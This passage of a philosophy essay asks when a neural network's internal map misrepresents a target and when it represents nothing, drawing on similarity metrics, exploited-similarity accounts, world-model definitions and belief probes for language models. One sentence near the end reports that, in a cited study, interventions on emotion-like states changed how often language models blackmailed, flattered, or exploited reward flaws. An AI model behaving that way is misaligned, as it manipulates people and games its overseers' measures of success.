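If "near enough" means making as many claims true as possible, we should swap the towns assigned to the states for D and E. The network's map of the road is then perfect, and its only fault is that two names lead to the wrong states. Since the swap corrects six distances but breaks two links, the map itself would count as wrong only if each link were worth more than three distances.

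Nothing in the arrangement determines how much a link should count. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, describes a similar difficulty as the main puzzle about theoretical definitions, because nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions help define its terms.

How closely something fits a role doesn't depend on an observer, so this half of Lewis's proposal can carry over to internal maps. The other half is a stipulation that requires speakers who use the word for whatever fits. A network's states have no such speakers, so something else would have to explain why the states represent the road rather than the other things they fit.

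### How wrong a picture can be

Philosophers of art disagree about whether a picture must have some minimum similarity to what it depicts. Robert Hopkins argues that pictures can misrepresent what they depict, but only up to a point. He holds that a picture depicts an object because viewers experience the two as similar in shape. A caricature can give a politician an enormous nose and still be a picture of him. But if a drawing looks exactly like a teapot, nobody can see the politician in it, and on this view it doesn't depict him.

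Gabriel Greenberg disagrees. Like Cummins, he separates a picture's content from its target. On this approach, the drawing's content is a teapot, but its target may still be the politician, in which case it is a very inaccurate picture of him.

Hopkins's limit depends on viewers, and a network's internal states have none. Researchers can plot activations on a screen, but whether the plot looks like a road depends partly on how they draw it, and what people see in the plot doesn't explain what the states represent inside the network. The distinction between content and target applies to networks more easily, but it supports the view that no mismatch is too large to count as misrepresentation. Intuitions about pictures therefore give little support to the threshold view of internal maps.

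### Weighting the relations that matter

The threshold view also needs a way to combine different kinds of error into one score. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a formula that compares two things by the features they share and the features that only one of them has. For an internal map and its target, the features can be relations:

similarity = shared ÷ (shared + α × invented + β × omitted)

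Here "shared" is the number of relations the map and the target have in common, and α and β are the weights of invented and omitted relations. Tversky's version also lets some features count more than others. If every relation counts equally and both weights are 1, the score is the number of shared relations divided by the total number of distinct relations in the map and the target combined.

Different weights make similarity depend on the direction of the comparison. Poznic describes studies in which people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. The formula gives this result if features peculiar to the country named first weigh more than those peculiar to the second and people can think of more features peculiar to China.

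In the five-town map, three neighbouring pairs survive, one is missing and one is invented. With equal weights, the map's score is 3 ÷ (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6. Tripling the weight of the invented pair lowers the score to 3 ÷ (3 + 1 + 3) = 3/7, or about 0.43. The table gives the same calculation for the other examples of five items in a row.

| Arrangement | Shared | Invented | Omitted | Score with equal weights | Score with invented relations tripled |
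|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towns, with D and E swapped | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Towns, with C and D swapped | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Lights on a string cut in one place | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lights on a string closed into a ring | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The two maps of the towns both had a correlation of 0.7 when we compared distances, but they get different scores here. The weights can also reverse a ranking. The ring matches the houses better than the cut string does if the weights are equal, but worse if invented relations count triple.

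Whether to triple the weight depends on what the map is for. Suppose a driver has enough fuel to travel one unit. If the map shows C and E as neighbours when they are two units apart, the driver may set out from C for E and run out of fuel halfway. If it doesn't show C and D as neighbours, the driver only misses a town within reach. An invented pair is therefore much worse than an omitted one for this driver. Someone making a rough list of nearby towns for a guidebook might treat the two errors alike.

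Michael Weisberg adapted Tversky's formula to scientific models in *Simulation and Similarity* (2013). He counts a system's attributes separately from the mechanisms that produce them, and scientists choose the weights to suit their goals. A scientist who only wants to predict what a system will do can give its mechanisms little weight, but one who wants to explain its behaviour has to give them more.

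A purpose can reasonably affect how accurate a map is, but a threshold also lets it affect whether the map represents anything at all. If the minimum is 0.5, the map with D and E swapped misrepresents the road for the guidebook writer but doesn't represent it at all for the driver, though the states are the same. Poznic can accept this for scientific models, because scientists choose both the model and the purpose. For a network, it would mean an investigator could turn a wrong map into no map by asking a different question about it.

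Defenders of the threshold view can make the score independent of the investigator's purposes by taking the weights from the network's own task. If training penalized invented pairs three times as heavily as omitted ones, invented pairs would count three times as much in the score. But this wouldn't explain why the minimum should be 0.5 and not 0.4.

### Making a wrong map worse

Any fixed minimum has the odd consequence that further damage to a map can stop its errors from counting as errors. Suppose again that the minimum is 0.5 and the weights are equal. The map with the order A, B, C, E, D scores 0.6, so it misrepresents the road. One of its errors is that E is nearer to A than D is. Now suppose that damage to the network also swaps the states for B and C, which gives the order A, C, B, E, D. This map keeps two of the road's neighbouring pairs, B–C and D–E, loses two and adds two that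 the road lacks, so it scores 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33. That is below the minimum, so the map no longer represents the road, and its placing of E nearer to A than D is no longer counts as an error.

The damage has added an error to the map, and on the threshold view the states are now too dissimilar to the road to represent its layout, even wrongly. The state for E is still nearer to the state for A than the state for D is, and the network may still answer that E is the nearer town. On the threshold view, that answer no longer comes from a false map of the road, as it did before the damage.

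The best reply is that a wrong map doesn't improve when it loses the ability to represent its subject. Suppose rain falls on a note that gives the time of a train. If the rain smudges a 1 so that it looks like a 7, the note gives the wrong time. If it washes away nearly all the ink, the note no longer gives any time, right or wrong, but the rain hasn't corrected it. A map with errors still works well enough to be about its subject, so it is better than a map that has lost this ability. Davidson's remark about blurred subjects supports this reply.

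Defenders can also deny that the minimum is a sharp line. Most ordinary distinctions have borderline cases. A smudged note, for example, may be neither clearly legible nor clearly illegible, and the damaged map could be a similar case. This makes it less strange that one more swap should matter, but defenders still need a reason to put the borderline range around 0.5 and not around 0.2.

The note stops giving the time because a reader can no longer work out a time from the marks that remain. A network need not undergo any comparable change when its map's similarity falls from 0.6 to 0.33, because it may go on using the arrangement as before and just get more answers wrong.

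Poznic argues that similarity explains why people can draw correct conclusions about a target from a model of it, and that without similarity their success would be a miracle. If he is right, the minimum could lie at the point where the map no longer leads to enough correct conclusions. The similarity score at that point would vary between networks, because it depends on which parts of the map each network uses. A network that answers questions only about A, B and C makes no mistakes with the map that has D and E swapped. After the damage, it would give wrong answers about B and C, while a network that answers questions only about D and E would do no worse than before.

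## The view that similarity must explain success

A wrong part of a map affects a network's answers only if the network uses that part. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski treat being used as part of what makes something a representation. They hold that internal states represent a target by resembling it only if the resemblance helps explain why a system succeeds at some task, and a lack of resemblance helps explain why it fails. *Exploited similarity* is structural similarity that a system's processing uses and that helps explain its success.

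If a traveller with a paper map crosses a strange city without getting lost, part of the explanation may be that the map matched the streets. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski think the same explanation works for internal maps that no person reads. On their account, similarity is literally one of the causes of success, whereas some philosophers treat talk of representations in the brain as a convenient gloss or a useful fiction.

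### Similarity as a variable

The account of causation comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that X causes Y if and only if, in some background circumstances, intervening to change X alone would change Y. The intervention must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. If researchers distorted a rat's internal map with a drug that also made the rat sleepy, its poor performance in a maze wouldn't show that the map mattered.

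Gładziejewski and Miłkowski let X be the degree of structural similarity between the vehicle and its target, ranging from no similarity to complete structural indistinguishability. Y is how well the mechanism containing the vehicle performs its function. They leave the measure of success open, so it could be how often the system reaches some standard at a task, or the probability that it will. Similarity causes success if raising X raises Y and lowering X lowers Y.

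Gładziejewski and Miłkowski illustrate this with an imagined experiment on rats, which can store separate maps for separate mazes. Researchers put a rat in a maze it has already learned, then alter the joint firing of its place cells so that the internal map matches the maze less well. If the rat exploits the match, it should get worse at finding food, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect its performance to fall in proportion to the distortion.

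Woodward's definition doesn't require success to change in proportion to similarity, and with simple maps it may not. Suppose a network reports the distances between the five towns on the road. Swapping the states for D and E lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.7 and the number of correct distances from ten to four. Similarity is still a cause of the network's success, because changing it changes the number of right answers.

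### Why the vehicle alone is not the cause

A researcher can change the similarity between a map and its target only by changing one of them. It may therefore seem simpler to say that the map's structure causes success and leave similarity out.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the structure of the vehicle determines what a system does, but its success also depends on the world. If we changed a rat's internal map and rebuilt the maze to match, the rat would take different turns and find the food as easily as before. We can see the same thing with the five towns by comparing two maps on two roads, one with towns D and E in their original places and one with them swapped.

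| | The road runs A, B, C, D, E | The road runs A, B, C, E, D |
|---|---|---|
| The map's order is A, B, C, D, E | Similarity 1, ten distances right | Similarity 0.7, four distances right |
| The map's order is A, B, C, E, D | Similarity 0.7, four distances right | Similarity 1, ten distances right |

Changing the map from the first order to the second changes the network's answers in the same way on both roads, but the network loses six correct answers on one road and gains six on the other. Woodward requires causal relationships to be systematic, so that we can say which values of X go with which values of Y, and stable across a range of background conditions. Here the similarity meets both requirements and the order of the map meets neither.

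This argument shows that the vehicle alone does not cause success. The vehicle and the target could still be joint causes, as a key and a lock jointly determine whether a door opens, with "similarity" just a name for the combinations that work. For wrong maps, it makes little difference which description we choose, since success depends on how well the vehicle fits the target either way.

A more practical difficulty is that no single measure of similarity is systematically related to success at every task. The map with D and E swapped and the map with C and D swapped have the same correlation, but a network asked to list neighbouring towns would do better with the first. For that task, X would have to be something like the number of shared neighbouring pairs. The account therefore requires choosing a measure that suits the task before judging how similar a map is.

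### How low the similarity can go

More similarity doesn't always help. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski point out that a map as complicated as its territory would take too much time and computation to build and use. An internal model that fits past data too closely predicts new data badly. For simplicity, they suppose that success rises with similarity from the lowest value of X up to some larger value, beyond which more similarity may do harm.

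They set an upper limit on the useful range but no lower one. They say that a mechanism can fail because its component is not "(sufficiently)" similar to the target, but they don't say how much similarity is sufficient. "Sufficiently" can't mean "similar enough to represent", because a map too inaccurate to be useful would then not be a map at all.

An invented example shows which minimums their account would allow. A network answers questions about which of two towns is nearer to a third, so guessing gets half of them right. Its success rate stays at 50 per cent until the similarity reaches 0.3, rises steadily to 95 per cent at 0.9, and then falls to 90 per cent for a perfect match.

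Suppose the map's similarity is 0.1. Raising it to 0.2 does not change the success rate, so if representation requires that small improvements help, the minimum similarity is 0.3. But raising it from 0.1 to 0.6 increases success from 50 to 72.5 per cent. Woodward's definition requires only that some intervention on X would change Y, and this one does. By that standard, similarity is causally relevant even at 0.1, the network fails because its map is bad, and there is no minimum.

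The account allows either answer, and Woodward's definition supports the second. Under the first, different networks would have different minimums, and further damage could still turn a wrong map into no map, which is also a problem for the threshold view.

If there is no minimum, no value of X marks the boundary. A system can have a wrong map with a similarity of only 0.2, as long as its success would change if the match changed. If its success would stay the same whatever the match, the arrangement represents nothing about the layout and is not a map, even with a similarity of 0.95.

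This view plausibly implies that an untrained network has no map. When all of a network's weights are random, its later layers have not learned to use the distances between states, so moving the states into the right places wouldn't reliably improve its answers. The view's verdict is harder to accept for a trained network in which somebody replaces only the states for the towns with random ones. The later layers still use the distances between states as distances between towns, so a better arrangement would help, and on this view the random states count as a terrible map. Similarly, if a driver mistakes a page of random dots for a road atlas, the mismatch explains why the driver gets lost, but many people would hesitate to say that the dots misrepresent the roads.

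### What it takes to use a correspondence

The philosopher Nicholas Shea developed the idea of exploitation independently of Woodward's definition. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), he observes that isomorphisms are too easy to find to determine what a state represents. Even when representations are clearly isomorphic to their targets, systems often use them in ways that don't rely on the isomorphism. Shea concludes that an isomorphism can help determine content only if the system uses it, which requires that it be usable.

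His 2018 book, *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines structural correspondence, and Artiga restates the definition in *Understanding Structural Representations*. It requires a pairing of states with target items under which a relation holds between two states if and only if the corresponding relation holds between their items. Taken literally, this doesn't allow approximate matches, so the map with D and E swapped fails the condition if each state is paired with the town whose name produces it.

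Shea also suggests a test that allows for degrees. As Artiga formulates it, we have evidence that a system exploits a correspondence if strengthening the correspondence makes the system more likely to perform its function and weakening it makes the system less likely to. A correspondence that could only be complete or absent could not be strengthened or weakened in this way. The definition and the test are compatible if actual maps only approximate the exact correspondence, or if the exact correspondence held while the system was acquiring its abilities and has since broken down. Both readings allow for wrong maps, but the second requires the system to have once had a perfect map, and few learning systems are likely to have had one.

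Lee and Calder put degrees into the conditions themselves. Williams quotes their 2023 summary of when structural representations explain something:

1. A system undertakes some task, such as navigating to a place.
2. The outcome depends on a mechanism with a component that structurally resembles items relevant to the task.
3. Success depends on the degree of structural similarity between the component and those items.

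The second condition doesn't specify how closely the component must resemble the items. The third can be met at any level of success, even a very low one. Lee and Calder's conditions also concern when a representation *explains*, so they leave open whether something that currently explains no success could still be a map.

### Two tests for language models

To apply these ideas to language models, Williams divides exploitation into two questions. The first, *causal sensitivity*, is whether relations between a network's internal states affect its later processing. The second, *success relevance*, is whether the network's success depends on how closely those relations correspond to relations in a particular target.

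An example of Shea's shows why the first question is needed. Neurons might differ slightly in hue, and some way of pairing them with things in a person's surroundings might make those differences mirror a relation between the things. But no process in the brain takes the difference in hue between two neurons as an input, so the match can't affect what the person does.

Williams finds some evidence of causal sensitivity in work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions about capital cities. When a model had seen that Paris is the capital of France and had to name the capital of Poland, its answer depended on whether a particular vector, or list of numbers, was added to the activations in certain layers. The model answered "Warsaw" with the vector and would have answered "Poland" without it. When the researchers added the same vector while the model processed other prompts, it turned "China"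 into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu".

The intervention often failed to change the answer and only moved the right city higher in the model's ranking of possible words. In 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. The experiment also doesn't show directly that the model compares two states. Williams speculates that the model might compute the step from the state for France to the state for Paris and then take the same step from the state for Poland. If so, a relation between states affects the output. But sensitivity to such steps wouldn't show sensitivity to distances in general, which a map of the five towns would require.

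Such a comparison needs information from both states at once. Williams suggests that a model's attention layers, which move information between words in the input, may provide it. A question that mentions both C and D would produce a state for each town, and later layers could respond to the distance between those states. If the network instead produced one state at a time and never combined them, it could not use the distance shown in the investigator's plot.

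A network can be causally sensitive to relations that mirror the wrong thing. Williams imagines that distances between states of a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Processing in the frog's brain may well respond to those internal distances, but the match with the asteroids doesn't explain how the frog catches flies.

Answering the second question therefore requires saying what counts as success. Williams judges success by the function a model acquired in training, which depends on what training reinforced. He imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. A model trained only to predict text still succeeds when it answers "Warsaw", because most people would write the same. If training had also rewarded true answers, "Warsaw" would be a failure. Success might also depend on a match with patterns in text rather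 than with the world, so investigators have to vary the two separately.

### A city rebuilt after training

A view that ties representation to success has difficulty accounting for failure. Suppose one network learned the streets of a city and gave good directions until planners rebuilt the centre, while another network never learned any city. Their internal states now match the new streets equally badly, and the networks give wrong directions equally often.

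If similarity has to explain present success, neither network represents the city, because neither has any success to explain. That is implausible for the network that learned the old streets. When someone asks it the way to the station, it directs them to where the station used to be. Its errors form a pattern, and an investigator can predict them from the arrangement of its states.

The first network has a history of success that the second lacks. On the view Williams takes from Shea, behaviour succeeds when it produces an outcome of a kind that helped create or reinforce the disposition to behave that way. Natural selection, learning from feedback and contributing to a system's own survival can all stabilise behaviour like this. Feedback reinforced the first network's directions because they got people to their destinations, and the directions worked because the network's states matched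 the old streets.

It is less clear what this history makes the map represent. The old arrangement could be a false map of the present city or an accurate map of a city that no longer exists. If training rewarded directions that worked when each question was asked, the map should be judged against the present city, and it is now wrong. If training rewarded answers about the streets in a particular year, the map is still right. Facchin's *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* distinguishes why a state represents anything from why it represents one target rather than another. Past success may explain only one of these.

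Two more networks test whether past success can separate a wrong map from no map. One is a copy of the first network that engineers retrain so that its later layers ignore the street states, which keep their old arrangement. The other has learned twenty cities, and its later layers can find routes through any arrangement of street states. It then receives arbitrary states for the streets of this city.

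| Network | Past success in this city | Later layers use the arrangement | The arrangement predicts its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the old streets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learned the old streets, then retrained to ignore them | Yes | No | No |
| Learned twenty other cities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never learned any city | No | No | No |

The last column varies with the third, not the second. Whether the arrangement explains present errors therefore depends on whether the network still uses it. Past success in the city is neither necessary nor sufficient. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's variables give the same result. Rearranging the states to match the new streets would improve the directions from the two networks whose later layers use those states, but not from the other two.

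Defenders of past success can answer that the network with twenty other cities has a relevant history, because its way of using maps succeeded elsewhere. Similarly, if a driver who has learned to read maps buys a bad map of a city they have never visited, it is a wrong map of that city from the start, even though it has never helped anyone get anywhere. On this view, past success explains why the network uses the states as a map of streets, even if that particular map has never led to success.

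This reply is better than requiring every map to have succeeded, but it requires the mechanism that uses the map to have succeeded in the past. Past success then helps determine what would count as a mistake. It can't distinguish a wrong map from no map on its own, because the network's current processing determines whether the arrangement is responsible for the network's mistakes.

A system can also detect that its map is wrong if it has another source of information about the city. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect most real systems to combine internal maps with detectors. The system uses the map to predict what the detectors will register, and it can correct the map when the reading differs from the prediction. For instance, a delivery robot with the old map would predict a church at a corner where its camera now detects a car park.

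### Maps and detectors

A detector is a state that occurs reliably in response to something and triggers a useful response. If damage scrambles the arrangement of the five town states, the state for D may still occur only when the input names D. The network could then answer correctly that D has a railway station while getting every distance wrong. A network that has lost its map of the road may therefore still represent the towns, because its states can remain useful as detectors.

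This matters only if maps and detectors differ. In *Representations gone mental* (2013), Alex Morgan argues that detectors already are structural representations. For example, a thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends by different amounts at different temperatures and switches the furnace on or off. The strip's shapes mirror the temperatures, because the shape for 33 °C is closer to the shape for 34 °C than to the shape for 17 °C. The thermostat seems to work because of this correspondence.

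Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer by considering an intervention on the thermostat's strip that makes its shape at 33 °C more like its shape at 17 °C. As long as the new shape occurs only at 33 °C and puts the furnace in the right state, the thermostat works as well as before, so its success doesn't depend on how the shapes relate to each other. By contrast, a road map with its towns scrambled would be useless to a driver who measured distances on it.

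In an ordinary thermostat, the strip closes a contact when it reaches a certain curvature, so scrambling the shapes would break the device unless somebody also rewired the furnace to respond to each shape separately. Similar rewiring could make a scrambled map harmless, because an engineer could store the right answer for each of the ten pairs of towns, and the network would no longer need the distances between the towns' states. The comparison between maps and detectors is therefore fair only if we specify what later processing responds to and hold that fixed while the structure changes.

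Artiga describes a biological case that needs less rewiring. A cell in a cricket's ear is active when a bat's ultrasound is present and inactive otherwise. Suppose the cell fires 50 times as fast when active as when inactive, and a substance raises this to 100 times. If the two states still correspond to the presence and absence of ultrasound, the cricket escapes as often as before. The ratio between the firing rates mirrors a ratio between sound frequencies, but the cricket doesn't exploit it.

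Gładziejewski and Miłkowski propose a second difference, in how behaviour is controlled. Someone who knows a route well can turn left at the church and right at the second crossing, responding to each landmark as it appears. Someone using satellite navigation follows instructions that depend partly on what the device has stored. Internal maps can also guide behaviour when the thing they represent is absent, as when a rat's place cells fire in the order of a route before the rat has taken it. This difference alone doesn't make a system a map user, because the internal process must also resemble its target well enough to be useful.

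Nirshberg and Shapiro hold that structural representations and indicators (another word for detectors) differ only in degree, not in kind. If they are right, a map that gradually loses its structure could become a detector without crossing a sharp line. A network might use positions to work out the distances between A, B and C but have a stored answer for the distance between D and E. The more answers it stored, the less it would depend on the map as a whole. But each answer either would or would not change if the states moved, so networks can differ in degree even if their ways of producing an answer differ in kind.

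Facchin thinks much of the argument about detectors confuses different things called "structural representation". In 2021 he argued that indicators must resemble their targets and depend on that resemblance. A garage door sensor that didn't switch on and off in step with the presence of a car would not indicate cars. He now says this is a resemblance between two sequences of events in time. He defines a structural map as a single vehicle whose parts mirror the parts of its target, and he withdraws his earlier claim that indicators are structural maps. He uses a separate category, structural spaces, for cases where the whole range of possible states mirrors a range of target states, as the readings of a thermometer mirror temperatures.

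The five town states belong with the structural spaces in this classification if each occurs only in response to its own town's name. Showing that the range of states mirrors the road would then establish no more than showing that thermometer readings mirror temperatures. An investigator would still need to find out whether the network uses the relations between the states.

### How much use is enough

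Artiga distinguishes five definitions of structural representation, each of which adds a requirement to the previous one. He gives a mechanism that seems to meet each definition.

| What the definition requires | A mechanism that seems to meet it |
|---|---|
| A structural correspondence explains how the system uses its states successfully | A cricket's ultrasound detector |
| The system also uses relations between the states | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar |
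| Some component responds to those relations | Neurons that fire in synchrony when they respond to properties of the same object |
| The system performs various mathematical operations on the states | An insect finding food by comparing its view with a stored snapshot |
| The system can use the states offline, without current input from the target | A rat planning a route with its place cells |

He doubts that any of these definitions supports the claim that structural representations are clear cases of representation *because* they exploit a correspondence. The early definitions apply even to very simple mechanisms. The later ones add features, such as offline use, that might by themselves explain why a rat's map seems so clearly to represent something. These features also don't always occur together. A body clock, for example, can keep time for days without light, but it may be no more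 than a detector used offline.

Artiga accepts that a correspondence can help to cause success, so his objection leaves most of Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's causal argument intact. He disputes the further step of inferring from this that the correspondence represents something. The boundary between a wrong map and no map does not require offline use or a variety of operations, because a network could misplace a town in a map that it used only to answer questions about the current input. But the boundary does depend on the choice between the second and third definitions.

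In Artiga's example, a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink, and bees from a nearby nest learn to associate pink with nectar. The link is useful until the paint disappears. On the second definition, the bees use a relation between two internal states that corresponds poorly to any lasting connection between pink and nectar, so the link can misrepresent that connection. Shea's account also requires a component that responds to the strength of the link, and Artiga thinks the bees probably lack one. If they do, the link is not a structural representation on Shea's account, so it can lead the bees to the wrong flowers without being a false map.

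## The view that representing itself comes in degrees

The bees' link between pink and nectar meets two of Artiga's five definitions and probably fails the third. We could say that the link is a representation to some extent, instead of choosing one definition and ruling it in or out. Likewise, a map with a similarity of 0.1 would barely represent the road. We would then not have to find the point at which a wrong map becomes no map at all.

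### Three claims about degree

Three claims can sound like this view. *Graded accuracy* is the claim that one representation can be more accurate than another. *Graded status* is the claim that one thing can be more of a representation than another. *Vague boundary* is the claim that things either represent or don't, but some borderline cases have no clear answer.

Suppose a jar holds 500 beans, and one guest guesses 480 while another guesses 90. The first guess is more accurate, but the second is just as much a guess about the jar, and not a borderline case of one. Accuracy comes in degrees here, but that gives us no reason to accept either of the other claims.

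A graded status also differs from a vague boundary. No exact moment separates childhood from adulthood, but a person of 50 is not more of an adult than a person of 30. "Adult" has a vague boundary without coming in degrees above it. "Tall" does come in degrees, because one of two clearly tall people can be taller than the other. To find out which claim somebody holds, we can ask about two maps that clearly represent the road, with similarities of 0.95 and 0.85. Someone who thinks the status is graded will say that the first map represents the road more. Someone who thinks only the boundary is vague will say that both maps represent it equally and the first is more accurate.

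A similarity score supports graded accuracy and nothing more. Anyone who wants graded status needs a further argument.

### Approximate world models

Researchers who study neural networks often ask whether a network has a "world model", but they mean different things by the term. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that experimenters can test. In their example, a network controls a robot vacuum cleaner by turning camera images of a living room into motor commands. The network has a world model if its internal states contain a simplified floor plan that shows where the robot is.

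The definition compares two routes from the room to the floor plan. One simplifies the room directly, using a function φ₁. The other films the room (α), runs the first part of the network on the images (*f*₁), and reads a floor plan off the resulting states (*g*). The network contains the model if both routes always give the same result:

φ₁(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) for every state *w* of the world.

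Both φ₁ and *g* must come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance. Without this restriction, every network would pass, because a researcher could choose any *g* and then define φ₁ to agree with it. In practice, *g* is often linear.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* if no comparably simple function could have read it off the raw input, and *emergent* if none could read it off the output. It is *causal* if it also predicts some aspect of what the network does. If *f*₂ is the rest of the network, *h* picks out that aspect of the output and φ₂ predicts it from the model, then

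*h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = φ₂(*g*(*z*)) for the internal states *z*.

One example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When they held it at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, the text was positive. The neuron doesn't determine the next character, so it explains only one aspect of the output.

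Trained networks rarely satisfy such equations exactly. In an appendix, Li and colleagues therefore say that the definition still applies when the equations hold to a good approximation, and that how good it must be depends on context. They think it was reasonable for Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas to infer a world model in 2021 from readings that were significantly better than chance but far from perfect. They suggest that an approximate fit is evidence of a world model that explains only part of the system's behaviour, and that rules of thumb may explain the rest.

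This describes some imperfect fits better than others, because the two equations can fail separately. Let φ₁ give each town's true position on the road, from 1 to 5, and let *g* map each internal state to a position. In the map with D and E swapped, *g* gives 5 for D and 4 for E, so the equation that links the map to the world fails for two of the five towns. But if the network computes every answer from these positions, the equation that links the map to the output holds exactly, and the map explains all the network's behaviour, including its mistakes.

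Another network might have a map with every town in the right place but use it to answer only half the questions. The map would then explain only part of what the network does. Calling both this map and a wrong one "approximate" hides the difference between them, so an experimenter should report separately how well the map matches the road and how well it explains what the network does.

The appendix also gives less support to graded status than it may seem to. How closely the equations hold and how much behaviour the model explains both come in degrees, and a standard of "good approximation" that depends on context suggests a vague or movable boundary. Neither point implies that a network with a looser fit has less of a world model.

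### Misrepresentation as a divergence between probabilities

Kiefer and Hohwy (2017) go further in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, starting from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts itself to reduce the errors. To do this, the brain needs a *generative model*, which assigns probabilities to possible causes and to the sensations each would produce. Given evidence *e*, the model implies a probability *p*(*h*|*e*) for each hypothesis *h* about the cause. These probabilities are often too hard to calculate exactly, so the brain uses an approximation, *q*(*h*).

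Kiefer and Hohwy measure misrepresentation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*h*) × log[*q*(*h*) ÷ *p*(*h*|*e*)]

The sum runs over all the hypotheses. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose an animal appears at dusk and could be a dog or a sheep. The generative model implies a probability of ¼ for a dog and ¾ for a sheep, but the approximation gives ½ to each. With logarithms to base 2, which give an answer in bits, the divergence is

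½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) + ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¾) ≈ 0.50 − 0.29 = 0.21.

The table shows what happens with other approximations.

| Probability of a dog under *q* | Probability of a sheep under *q* | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |

Kiefer and Hohwy count any divergence above zero as misrepresentation, so even the second row is slightly wrong. This criterion distinguishes accurate representation from misrepresentation, but not misrepresentation from a lack of representation. The divergence also has no general maximum. If the generative model had assigned a dog a probability of one in a thousand, certainty that it was a dog would have produced a divergence of about 10 bits.

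So far the comparison is between two parts of the same system, which could agree and both be wrong. Kiefer and Hohwy therefore add an objective measure, KL(*p*(*h*|*e*) ‖ *c*(*h*)), where *c* stands for the probabilities that hold in the environment. If three out of four animals seen in these conditions are dogs, the generative model, which gives a dog a probability of ¼, diverges from *c* by 0.79 bits, even when *q* matches the model perfectly. An outside observer would find *c* hard to determine, but the internal measure is available to the system itself. Kiefer and Hohwy expect the internal measure to follow the objective one over time, because the system keeps correcting its predictions against the world.

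They also defend something close to the view that representing comes in degrees. They say that a model represents the world only in an indefinite way early in learning and ends with fairly determinate hypotheses. Because the same process creates and tests the hypotheses, they see no sharp point at which representing begins.

Kiefer and Hohwy conclude that ignorance and structural misrepresentation are not deeply different. They consider a system with a single "dog-or-sheep" hypothesis where a better system would have two. The cruder system might seem ignorant rather than wrong, since it merely lacks a distinction. But if dogs and sheep cluster around two different sizes, it will fit both with one bell curve and predict too many medium-sized animals.

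The example works for a model that already represents animals but leaves something out. It doesn't extend to a system with no model of animals, and the formula doesn't help there, because it requires only two lists of probabilities for the same outcomes and would also give a figure for two unrelated biased coins. Kiefer and Hohwy accept that something more is needed. On their account, misrepresentation occurs against a background of exploitable similarity sufficient to ground content. They also provisionally require a strict homomorphism between two networks of causes before the networks count as similar to any degree. Depending on the direction of the mapping, one omitted or invented link could break it. Their scale therefore applies only to networks that pass a strict yes-or-no test.

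The table shows a further problem with treating the divergence as a measure of how much a system represents. A system that has learned nothing about animals might give each hypothesis a probability of ½, which is 0.21 bits from the right answer. A system that has learned something false, and gives a dog a probability of ¾, is 0.79 bits away. If a smaller divergence meant more representation, the ignorant system would represent the animal more than the mistaken one does. Having no model is therefore not the far end of a scale from accurate to inaccurate.

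### Conditions for something like a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make the clearest case for graded status, because they apply it to several conditions at once. They propose four conditions for a language model to have an internal representation of truth, meaning a way of marking sentences as true or false that helps determine what the model writes. Researchers look for such a representation with a *probe*, a small separate model that takes the language model's activations as input and is meant to recover what the language model believes.

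| Condition | What it requires | Why it is hard to meet or not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs | Probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained fell from over 80 per cent accuracy to 40–60 per cent on common facts when the test included negated sentences |
| Coherence | The readings are consistent across negations, combinations and rephrasings | Other properties are coherent too, such as being believed by most Westerners |
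| Uniformity | The same way of reading the states works across subjects | Marks and Tegmark found different directions for truth in positive and negative statements about cities |
| Use | The model relies on the state in a way appropriate to belief | Nobody understands the model's overall algorithm well enough to test this in general |

Herrmann and Levinstein say that a state can meet these conditions to different degrees, and that the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of the state as belief-like. This status also depends partly on the interpreters, because they want the state both to play the role of a belief inside the model and to be useful to researchers. If better techniques showed that one decoding method works across many subjects, the state would meet the uniformity condition better even though the model hadn't changed.

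Their account of error is more helpful for internal maps. They think a model's representations of truth aren't worth calling beliefs if they are inaccurate and the errors don't affect its performance. This verdict doesn't apply when the errors do affect performance, although they still require reasonable accuracy on suitable questions. Harding proposed a separate condition for linguistic properties, that a state must be able to misrepresent. They see no need for it here, because a model that can mark sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly.

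An individual belief can therefore be completely false while the system that produces it is strongly belief-like. Likewise, in the five-town example, the position of D can be plainly wrong and still be fully a representation of where D is. If anything besides accuracy comes in degrees, it is how far the whole arrangement works as a map.

A state can meet each of the four conditions to a different degree. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the conditions to states that language models seem to use as representations of emotion. The evidence for use is strongest, because interventions on these states changed how often models blackmailed, flattered, or exploited flaws in the way a task rewarded them. Coherence has partial support, and uniformity is not yet established. Accuracy has no direct counterpart, since an emotion isn't true or false. Judging how representational such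 a state is overall would require deciding how much each condition counts.

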